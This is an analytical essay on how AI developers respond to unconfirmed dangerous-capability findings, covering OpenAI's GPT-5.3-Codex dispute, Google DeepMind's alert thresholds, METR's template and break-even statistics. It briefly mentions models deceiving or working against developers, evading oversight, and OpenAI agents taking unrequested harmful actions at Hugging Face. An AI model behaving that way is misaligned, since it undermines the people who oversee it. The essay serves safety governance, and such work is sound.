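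Telling the public early is harder to defend on these grounds, since outsiders can't ask follow-up questions. With Astra, OpenAI still announced its unconfirmed finding the day after reaching it.

The case for waiting is weaker for safeguards against misuse than for a halt, because a company can't undo the harm if someone uses the model in an attack while the tests are still running.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

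A company that acts before a finding is confirmed must still decide how many of the threshold's duties to take on. OpenAI and its critics argued about this after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. The same had been true of ChatGPT agent in biology.

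The model had passed the preset bar on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which no earlier model had done. In the most realistic test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. However, a pass required only one success in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, separately tested the model on multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. Someone who favoured waiting could reasonably have said that the evidence was insufficient. OpenAI partly agreed, since it regards passing all three tests as necessary for High but not enough.

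OpenAI's 2025 framework lists four responses to a High result in cybersecurity. The table compares them with what the company reported for this model.

| Response listed for High | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Security controls against theft | Access controls, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring |
| Safeguards against misuse for external release | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account enforcement, and identity checks for some users |
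| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Not required, in OpenAI's view; the company monitored internal use after the fact |
| Contributions to cyber defence | Free access to a security tool for selected open-source projects, and a programme for vetted defenders |

The argument was about the third row, safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model deceiving its developers or working against them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group said this broke SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Violations can lead to fines of millions of dollars.

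OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in substitute tests, and that the company's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

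The framework mostly supports the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in a description of the risks, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can fairly say that the description explains why the safeguards exist, and that a model without long-range autonomy would pose less of this particular risk. But a reader checking what the company had promised would naturally look at the list of requirements.

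OpenAI accepted that treating the model as High activated the associated safeguards, but disputed which safeguards those were. It never argued that it owed fewer safeguards because the High rating was provisional, so the case doesn't show that a provisional rating brings lighter duties than a confirmed one.

OpenAI handled two uncertain findings differently. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model might have it. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model lacked that ability. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praised the first decision and argued that the same reasoning should have applied to the second. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for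 completing tasks autonomously.

That criticism seems right, because OpenAI itself wrote that its internal monitoring looked at activity only afterwards and so could not prevent harm well enough to meet the company's own standard for internal deployment. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave, which is somewhat reassuring, but the safeguards were meant for cases where that judgement was wrong.

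The question came up again in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the rule in a future version of its framework and was still preparing that revision in August.

Laws like SB 53 could make companies less willing to act before a finding is confirmed. If a provisional rating brings every duty of a confirmed one, and the state can fine a company for missing any of them, the company's lawyers may advise it to wait for confirmation or to promise less in the first place. thezvi noted that the law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. He also thought the possible fines were too small to justify delaying the model even a day, so for now a company probably has more to fear from the publicity.

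## The case for graded alerts and safety margins

A developer can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one surprising score, it might only repeat the test and tell the head of safety. If expert testing then pointed the same way, it could remove the model's internet access or limit which staff use it. It would stop a training run only on much stronger evidence. On this view, asking whether a company should "act" on an unconfirmed finding makes little sense, because acting could mean repeating a test or halting development, which costs far more.

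A false alarm then does little damage. The company has probably spent a few days on tests and annoyed some engineers before it learns the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, the company's leaders already know about the finding and the longer tests are under way. The approach also avoids the best objection to acting early, which was about long halts rather than filters or monitoring.

But a graded policy takes more preparation than a single rule, because someone has to decide in advance which result triggers which step. Google DeepMind has built its policy around such triggers.

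### How Google DeepMind sets its alerts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches the critical level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to each critical level, and it sets an alert threshold below each one.

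The alert should go off while there is still time to respond. Google designs it to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The safety margin, which Google calls a "safety buffer", therefore has to be at least as large as the improvement Google expects between assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that when a model scores below the alert, the company infers that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. Once a model reaches the alert, Google can't assume this and has to check later models individually.

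When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, either security against theft of the model's weights or protections against misuse by its users, such as refusal training and monitoring. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. The framework sets no deadline for the plan.

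The 2024 version was more specific about when to test. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.1, it runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google can also test more often if rapid progress is shrinking the safety margin. This avoids a lot of repetitive testing, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a three-month interval, because only Google can decide whether a version has improved "materially".

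Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers the ability to evade oversight. A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google applies its safeguards and its decisions about acceptable risk to this tier "proportionately".

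### What followed the Gemini alerts

At least five Gemini models have reached an alert threshold, and each time Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. The 2025 results in the table come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the later results come from the models' cards, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Alert reached | What followed |
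|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cybersecurity | Google confirmed that the model was below the critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Google at first could not rule out the critical level for weapons, but did so after more analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cybersecurity | Google kept its safeguards in place |
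| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cybersecurity | Google ran extra tests and kept its safeguards in place |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Google released the model with updated safeguards |

The cybersecurity alert also led Google to test models that it might otherwise have cleared by comparing them with another model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the company already considered both models unlikely to reach any critical level because Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't. It still gave them extra cybersecurity tests because earlier models in the series had reached that alert. Both were below the critical level, but Google strengthened the safeguards on Gemini 3.6 Flash anyway.

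Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original cybersecurity benchmark, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The original set could show almost no further improvement, so Google needed the harder one to keep measuring how far models were from the critical level.

The weapons alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash came from testing in which some experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google placed the model below the critical level because its average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards certain details. The distinction seems reasonable because the critical level concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who would often lack the knowledge to steer the model. It is less reasonable if they can get that knowledge elsewhere.

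Google DeepMind handles the most serious doubts much as Anthropic does. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds matching safeguards. A company can therefore act on doubt near the capability threshold and still use a graded policy for weaker, earlier evidence.

### When fuller testing begins

Developers also test in stages, because they can't run a two-day trial with volunteers on every checkpoint. OpenAI runs frequent automated tests and follows up some results with a slower "deep dive". When a score exceeds the preset threshold, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to order a deep dive.

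The group can use this discretion to be more cautious or less. OpenAI took a cautious view of GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity scores, but a less cautious group could have accepted a reassuring explanation for them and never ordered longer tests.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leaders, removes much of that discretion. The developer starts with benchmarks that cost little to run. Some measure general ability, such as mathematics and programming, and others skills more closely tied to a danger, such as working with laboratory protocols or finding flaws in code. The developer begins fuller testing if the model reaches the limit set for any one benchmark, or if it has been specially trained on chemical or biological data.

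METR leaves the limits blank for companies to fill in, but wants the limits for dangerous skills to be well below the scores of human experts and leading models. On one test of biology protocols, the average expert scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 model scored 33%, so the limit would have to be below 33%. When a model reaches a limit, a named person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation.

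The fuller tests are meant to find tasks that any dangerous model could do but this model can't, even after fine-tuning and a serious effort to make it succeed. A company committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangers the tests have ruled out. For any danger that remains, the developer must add the required safeguards or halt until it can. It repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

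An automatic trigger suits a company that is catching up, but it would be much less useful to a leading developer. METR based its example limits on the models of early 2024, so any new frontier model would exceed them. METR also warns that the later stages of its template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. Those companies need early tests that their models do not already pass.

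### A ladder of responses

Developers have already combined some of the middle steps. On 30 September 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google would, for the time being, give only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model.

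The table lists six responses, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | Evidence used or proposed | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | A surprising score or a fault in the test, as when OpenAI repeated two simulated attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex | There is nothing to undo |
| Inform the safety lead | A preset score on a cheap test; METR would tell the chief executive and an auditor too | The team can correct its report the next day |
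| Restrict access | A serious danger the developer can't rule out, as with OpenAI's Astra | Quickly, but staff don't get back the work they missed |
| Strengthen security | A model at a critical level, or sometimes approaching one, for Google DeepMind; a threshold Anthropic couldn't rule out, for Claude Opus 4 | The developer can remove the controls but not recover what it spent on them |
| Hold release | Safety concerns, for Gemini 4 Argon; security that the developer has not yet confirmed is adequate, in METR's template | By releasing the model, though the company has lost sales in the meantime |
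| Pause training | A model that has reached Critical, under OpenAI's 2025 framework; security still unconfirmed after four weeks, in METR's template | Training can restart from a checkpoint, but the lost time is gone |

A developer that took these steps in order would often act too late. Security is expensive, so it comes fairly late in the sequence, but it also takes months to build. The developer therefore has to start building it while the evidence is still too weak to justify switching anything on. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this, and Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

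Which precaution should come first also depends on when exposure to the risk would start. If a model might attack computer systems on its own, the developer should cut off its network access first, because delaying the release doesn't reduce risks inside the company. If the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer can delay the release and probably let staff keep using the model under ordinary controls.

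Google's framework makes a similar distinction, but perhaps in the wrong place. For cybersecurity and the other misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only when a model is released outside the company. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing a model. Those controls don't address a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Google handles that risk separately, through its levels for AI research and evading oversight, which do apply to high-risk internal use. The framework therefore wouldn't require extra deployment safeguards for a model used inside Google that was very good at hacking but had reached neither of those levels.

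### Defaults and deadlines

A ladder doesn't specify how long a developer can stay on one step while it gathers more evidence. The developer can choose a deadline in advance, along with a default step to take if the question is still unresolved by then.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority monitoring alerts, announced in August 2026, combines graded alerts with a safety margin. Because the default is to pause the activity, nobody has to prove that the model did something dangerous or persuade a reluctant manager to intervene. If the investigation is slow, the activity stops while investigators keep working.

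The rule concerns a model's behaviour, not its capability. Staff can often check an alert about behaviour by reading the record of what the model did, and a pause may interrupt only one piece of work. No test team could find out in half an hour whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so a capability finding would need a deadline of days or weeks.

METR's template comes closest to this. Once a developer starts the fuller tests, it has four weeks to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't confirm this in time, it must halt frontier development until it can. The four weeks run from the start of the tests rather than from a result, so a developer can't delay the halt by leaving the tests unfinished.

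The length of the deadline largely determines whether the company is in effect acting on doubt or waiting for confirmation. Suppose expert tests take 20 days (all the numbers here are invented). If the company restricts the model unless the tests clear it within 10 days, it will restrict almost every model that triggers an alert. If it allows 60 days, the tests will nearly always finish first, and the deadline will matter only when something goes wrong with them.

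Deadlines can also encourage people to clear a model too quickly. An engineer who wants to keep working has an incentive to decide just before the deadline that the alert was false. OpenAI's requirement for conclusive evidence makes that harder, and METR's template requires an outside organisation to agree before the company can rule out a danger.

### Postponing the costly step

The most serious worry about graded policies is that a company will use the easy steps to avoid the harder ones. It can always order one more test, and each delay looks reasonable by itself.

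By August 2026, Google's Gemini models had been reaching the cybersecurity alert for at least a year, and Google had responded by running more tests and keeping or improving its safeguards. A graded policy should produce this response if the models are below the critical level, but a company putting off a difficult decision would respond the same way, so it is hard to tell from outside which is happening. An alert that every leading model reaches no longer gives much warning. A second alert closer to the critical level would help show whether the models were still approaching it.

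A developer can also move the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. Google revised its framework the next month, and in November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert under the new version. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had improved on a set of biology benchmarks, including a notable gain over Deep Think on cloning questions, and had shown no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind explained that it now assesses more directly the real-world harm a model would add and focuses less on capability in isolation.

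That is a sensible reason to change a threshold. Google also kept its weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert again the following August, so models could still trigger it after the change. But Google made the change only weeks after a model had reached the old alert, and people outside the company had little way to check whether it did so because of better science or for convenience.

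The way a developer combines its scores can matter as much as where it puts the threshold. On one AI research task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The model didn't reach the alert for AI research because Google DeepMind used its average score across all the tasks. An average is less likely to set off a false alarm over one lucky result, but it can hide a skill that is dangerous by itself.

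These choices would matter less if someone outside the company reviewed them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new lower tier but criticised the framework's thin section on governance, its reliance on internal judgement and its limited external accountability. Under METR's template, a committee would approve any change at least two weeks before it took effect, and the company would publish the change in a changelog. A developer could go further and apply a new threshold only to models it hasn't tested yet, so that it never sets a threshold after seeing the results the threshold will apply to.

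None of this helps if a model improves so much between two tests that it passes both the alert threshold and the capability threshold. The developer would then have no time left for the less demanding steps.

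## Working out when early escalation pays

People who hold the three positions all compare the harm from a late response with the harm from a false alarm, but they estimate the two differently. The examples below use simple arithmetic and invented numbers to show how far apart their estimates have to be before the decision changes.

### How much one test result changes the odds

A developer first needs the probability that the model is dangerous, which can be much lower than the test's accuracy. Suppose the developer estimates, before testing, a 10% chance that a new model has reached a capability threshold. A quick test flags 90% of the models that have reached it, but also 20% of those that haven't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 270 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability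 from 10% to one third.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a result occurs with dangerous models as with harmless ones. Here the ratio for a flag is 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same flag would raise a starting estimate of 1% to only about 4%, and one of 50% to about 82%. Two people who agree on how accurate the test is can therefore still disagree on how likely the finding is to be real.

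### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous and c the one-off cost of a false alarm. Let h be the expected harm per week if a dangerous model runs without safeguards, and d the lead time, here the number of weeks until confirmation. If the developer waits, the expected loss is p × h × d. If it escalates now, the expected loss is (1 − p) × c. It should therefore escalate now if

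p × h × d > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (c + h × d).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The cost c counts only when the model is harmless, because a dangerous model needs the safeguards anyway and the developer would pay for them a few weeks later.

Suppose c and h are both 10, in millions of dollars or any other common unit. If confirmation takes one week, the break-even probability is 10 / 20, or 50%. One flag has raised the probability to only a third, so the developer should wait. If confirmation takes four weeks, the break-even probability falls to 10 / 50, or 20%, and the developer should escalate. The two choices are equally good when confirmation takes exactly two weeks.

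The test result is the same in each case, so a team can't decide from the score alone. One of the most useful things it can find out on the first day is how much time the longer tests will take.

### Costs that grow every week

A one-off cost is a fair description of installing a security control. It doesn't describe a pause, which costs more the longer it lasts. If a false alarm costs k per week, the expected loss from escalating is (1 − p) × k × d. Both sides of the comparison now contain d, so it cancels, and the developer should escalate if

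p > k / (k + h).

When k and h are both 10, the break-even probability is 50%, whether confirmation takes a week or a year. If the probability is one third, a pause is worthwhile only if each week of it costs less than 5, which is half the weekly harm from a dangerous model.

Slow confirmation is therefore a good reason to add a safeguard with a one-off cost, but not to start a pause. Most safeguards have both a one-off cost and a continuing one. A filter, for example, might cost 10 to set up and 1 for each week that it blocks legitimate questions. Its break-even probability would be 26% if confirmation took four weeks and 11% if it took 39, but it would never fall below 9%, however long confirmation took.

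The developer also loses something by pausing when the model is dangerous. This loss doesn't affect the rule if the pause would last equally long whenever it started, for example because engineers need six weeks to build the safeguards. If starting early just adds d weeks to the pause, the developer loses k per week whether or not the model is dangerous, and the break-even probability rises to k / h. If k and h are both 10, that is 100%, so an unconfirmed finding would never justify the pause.

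### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that escalating now makes protection start d weeks sooner and that the model is exposed to risk for all of those weeks, but either assumption can be false. Suppose confirmation takes four weeks, safeguards take two weeks to prepare, and the only risk comes from outside users, who get access after three weeks. If the developer escalates now, the safeguards are ready before outsiders can use the model. If it waits, they are ready after six weeks, so the model is exposed for three weeks rather than four, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 25%. If outsiders got access after five weeks, waiting would leave only one week of exposure, and a probability of one third would not be enough to justify escalating now.

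The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, h falls by half, and the break-even probability with four weeks to confirmation rises to one third, which equals the estimated probability after the flag.

Harm may also arrive unevenly from week to week. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and the developer can't get them back. In that case, h has to be the chance of a theft in a given week multiplied by all the harm it would cause.

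The hardest assumption to meet is that the developer knows d. Anthropic still had no answer about Claude Opus 4 after nine months. If d is 39 weeks instead of four, and c and h stay at 10, the break-even probability falls to 2.5%. A developer that decided to wait because it expected an answer in a month would have made a serious mistake.

### How the three positions fit the rule

Someone who wants to act whenever danger can't be ruled out probably believes that h is very large, d is long, or both. If h × d is a hundred times c, the break-even probability is about 1%, and few ambiguous findings would fall below that. Someone who wants to wait may expect a quick confirmation or little harm in the meantime, or may be thinking of an expensive response such as a halt.

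People who prefer a graded response are applying the rule separately to each step. The table does this for four steps, assuming that confirmation takes four weeks, h is 10, and each step on its own would prevent all of the harm.

| Response | Invented cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Limit which staff can use the model | 2 | 5% |
| Add filters | 10 | 20% |
| Hold the release | 40 | 50% |
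| Halt development | 160 | 80% |

At a probability of one third, the developer would limit access or add filters, but wouldn't hold the release or halt development. If filters already prevent 90% of the harm, holding the release can prevent only the remaining tenth, and its break-even probability rises from 50% to 91%. A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason to postpone a more disruptive step when milder precautions work, but this also gives it a motive to exaggerate how well its filters work.

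### When to test again first

The developer could also run another quick test before deciding. Doctors face a similar choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test first if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

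The same method works here. Suppose a second test takes one week and has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent of the first test's, and the developer adds safeguards if it flags the model. Confirmation takes four weeks, and c and h are 10. For a model with a one-third chance of being dangerous, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Wait four weeks for confirmation | 13.3 |
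| Add safeguards now | 6.7 |
| Test again for a week, then decide | 5.7 |

If the model is dangerous, waiting for the second test exposes people to it for an extra week, but the test saves the developer from most false alarms. It is the best choice when the probability is between about 7% and 38%. Below 7% the developer should carry on until the finding is confirmed, and above 38% it should add the safeguards immediately.

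This result depends heavily on the second test being quick. If it took two weeks, the expected loss would rise to 8.7, and adding safeguards at once would be better. The second test also has to be able to produce a different result from the first. If both tests miss the same skill because the testers prompt the model badly, the second test adds very little.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

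The break-even rule applies once a developer has a finding, and a safety margin is meant to produce that finding early enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes developers setting the margin in effective compute or in months, then choosing the test result that would indicate they were that far from the capability threshold.

Suppose the capability threshold is 70 points on some test and the model gains 2 points a week. The developer tests it every four weeks, needs two weeks to confirm a finding, and then four weeks to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alert threshold and nobody tests it again for four weeks. The safeguards are then ready ten weeks after that score, and the model has gained 20 points in the meantime.

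The margin also has to allow for errors in the score. If repeated tests of the same model typically vary by 3 points (one standard deviation), the developer can subtract 1.645 × 3, or 4.9 points. A score would then fall short of the model's usual result by more than that allowance only 5% of the time. Finally, suppose the elicitation gap is 8 points. The alert threshold is therefore

70 − 20 − 4.9 − 8 = 37.1.

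If the developer prepares safeguards while it confirms the finding, the two weeks of confirmation no longer add to the delay. The model then gains only 16 points, and the alert threshold rises to 41.1. The table shows some other changes.

| Arrangement | Growth to allow for | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm first, then prepare safeguards | 20 points | 37.1 |
| Prepare safeguards while confirming | 16 points | 41.1 |
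| Prepare while confirming, and test every two weeks | 12 points | 45.1 |
| Build safeguards in advance and switch them on at the alert | 8 points | 49.1 |
| Confirm first, then prepare, but the model gains 4 points a week | 40 points | 17.1 |

An alert threshold of 37.1 is only slightly more than half the capability threshold of 70. A model that scored 38 would need another 16 weeks of steady growth to reach 70, and its training might end long before then. If the developer's last model scored 45, every better model after it would set off the alert on its first test, and the alert would be as uninformative as Anthropic's quick biology tests became.

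The margin is so wide partly because it allows for several kinds of bad luck at once: the model crosses the line just after a test, its score is unusually low, and the elicitation gap is at its full size. That caution makes sense if missing a dangerous model would be a disaster. But most of the margin, 20 of its 32.9 points, comes from delay, so the developer can narrow it most by testing more often or building safeguards in advance.

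The last row is more worrying, because the developer can't choose how fast its models improve. If it expects 2 points a week and gets 4, an alert threshold of 37.1 triggers far too late. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to produce some of the information needed here. They estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and they can give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. They also decide when to run lighter tests, for example after a certain time or amount of training compute.

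*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Google for not describing its safety buffer or what determines how often it tests. The review also objected to making tests depend on noticing a jump in capability, since by then the jump may be too large for safeguards to catch up. The calculation supports this objection, because a developer that tests only after it notices an improvement has no fixed testing interval to use in it.

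The test also has to work across the whole margin. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulated models that become steadily more dangerous on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. When tests covered the whole scale evenly, a weak set of tests detected the crossing 1.5 points late on average, and a strong set, with four times the detection rate, detected it 0.5 points late. When there were few tests above 6, the weak set never detected the crossing in about 40% of runs, and the strong set in about 10%.

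A lower threshold gave the tests more chances to detect the crossing. But Bova and colleagues assumed that tests never wrongly flag a model, so their simulation shows how a low alert threshold benefits a developer without accounting for false alarms.

### Testing until the answer is clear

A developer can also shorten d by stopping its tests as soon as they have answered the question. Wald (1945) developed a method for this in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each result, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios obtained so far. The tester accepts one hypothesis if the product rises above an upper limit, accepts the other if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise continues testing.

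With the quick test from the earlier example, each flag multiplies the ratio by 4.5 and each pass divides it by 8. If the developer will accept roughly a 5% chance of each kind of error, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Two flags in a row give 20.25, enough to stop and conclude that the model is dangerous. Two passes give 1/64, enough to conclude that it's harmless. One of each gives about 0.56, which is between the limits, so the developer tests again.

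Wald's method is for deciding when to reach a conclusion, which can be later than the time to act. After the first flag, the sequential test would still be running, but the probability of danger was already one third, above the 20% needed to justify filters when confirmation takes four weeks. Even after the second flag, the probability would be only 69%, because the developer started from 10%, and that wouldn't justify the halt in the earlier table.

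The UK AI Security Institute has built a modern version for AI tests, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). The software keeps testing a model until the estimate of its success rate is precise enough or has stopped improving. In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%. The final scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

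Stopping early is riskier when a model almost always fails, because one rare success may be the evidence that matters, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Pilditch's software therefore treats its estimate as five times less precise when the success rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so he checked this feature separately.

These savings reduce d only if repeated attempts by the model take up most of the confirmation time. They would barely shorten a trial in which volunteers spend two days planning with a model's help. When d does fall, the case for waiting gets stronger. In the running example, cutting confirmation from four weeks to one raises the break-even probability from 20% to 50%.

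A developer also can't safely use ordinary statistics and stop whenever the result looks convincing. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient model testing, warns that standard intervals may become invalid if an evaluator keeps checking them and uses the results to decide when to stop. The same problem affects tests at successive checkpoints. If a test wrongly flags 20% of harmless models and its errors are independent, a model that stays harmless through ten checkpoints has an 89% chance of at least one flag. Developers can use methods that remain valid whenever the tester stops, but these usually need more data to reach the same precision.

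### Watching for a change

Wald's method treats the model as fixed. During training the model keeps changing, so the developer also has to detect when it crosses the threshold. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. They developed it for factories, where an inspector takes regular measurements and wants to know as soon as a machine goes wrong.

The simplest method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest measurement and can miss a small change. In the 1950s, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements. His method, CUSUM, keeps a running total that rises when a result looks like the changed state and falls when it looks normal, but never below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later problem. The inspector raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit.

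The limit determines the balance between delay and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy series rises very slightly after 500 measurements. CUSUM detected the change 60 measurements later with the limit at 2. Lowering the limit to 1 would have made detection faster, but it caused a false alarm at measurement 112.

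The mathematician Albert Shiryaev's rule starts with a probability that the change happens at each step. It updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm once that probability is high enough. The earlier Bayes example is the first step of this method if the model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold before each checkpoint. One flag raises the probability that it has crossed to one third. By the next checkpoint the model has had another chance to cross, so the probability is 40% before anyone tests it again. A second flag would raise it to 75%, and a pass would lower it to 8%.

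Shiryaev's method minimises the average delay for a given chance of a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this is equivalent to choosing how many steps of delay are as bad as one false alarm. That number plays the same role as c divided by h in the break-even rule. Unlike the break-even rule, Shiryaev's problem has no date on which confirmation settles the matter, so it may suit a developer whose longer tests never give a clear answer.

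Veeravalli and Banerjee also simulated how reducing false alarms affects the delay in detecting a change. The change was fairly large, equal to one standard deviation of the measurements. With a 12% chance of a false alarm, the average delay was about 7 measurements. Cutting the chance to 0.6% doubled the delay to 14, and cutting it to 0.06% raised the delay to 19. Once false alarms are rare, making them ten times rarer adds only four or five measurements.

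That trade-off works well in a factory that measures something every minute. But a developer that tests every four weeks would need about six months to get 7 measurements, and more than a year to get 14. By then it would probably have released the model and trained another. At the same false-alarm rate, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many measurements.

Running more tests at each checkpoint would help, but less than the basic formulas predict, because they assume independent measurements. Tests of one model share its prompts, its tools and often the same testers, so one bad choice can affect them all. CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule also require the tester to know how results are distributed before and after the change. A factory can learn this from thousands of parts made by working and broken machines, but AI developers have few, if any, models that everyone agrees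 are dangerous, and the "before" distribution keeps shifting as a model improves. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, which makes later results hard to compare with earlier ones.

Xie and colleagues describe extensions for some of these problems, such as comparing the data with many possible changes when the tester doesn't know which one to expect. These extensions may become useful for monitoring a released model, which produces far more data than a series of checkpoints. For capability tests, the main lesson is probably to combine each new score with the earlier results rather than judge it alone.

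Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar combination, modelled on banking regulation. Recent trends would set a basic level of control over models that companies use internally. If a model crossed a threshold in a dangerous-capability test, the controls would tighten immediately, even if the trend had not yet risen. Mehta would measure the trend over a few weeks to a few quarters, to match how quickly AI capabilities double. The trend makes it harder for a developer to game one test, and the threshold guards against a sudden jump in capability. But one faulty test would be enough to tighten the controls, so the immediate response should be easy to undo.

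### Estimating the harm and deciding who pays

A developer has to estimate h by judging how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, because even a perfect test wouldn't measure it. With c at 10 and confirmation four weeks away, someone who puts h at 1 should wait unless the probability of danger exceeds 71%, while someone who puts it at 100 should escalate at anything above 2.4%. A hundredfold disagreement about h is quite possible for a rare catastrophe, and it accounts for nearly all the difference between the positions.

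Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many current thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about actual attacks. They recommend Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked parts, give each part a probability and update the result as evidence arrives. They demonstrate the method on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing is a good place to start because it happens constantly and leaves plenty of data. Engineered pandemics offer much less data, so an estimate of h for biology would still rest mainly on expert judgement.

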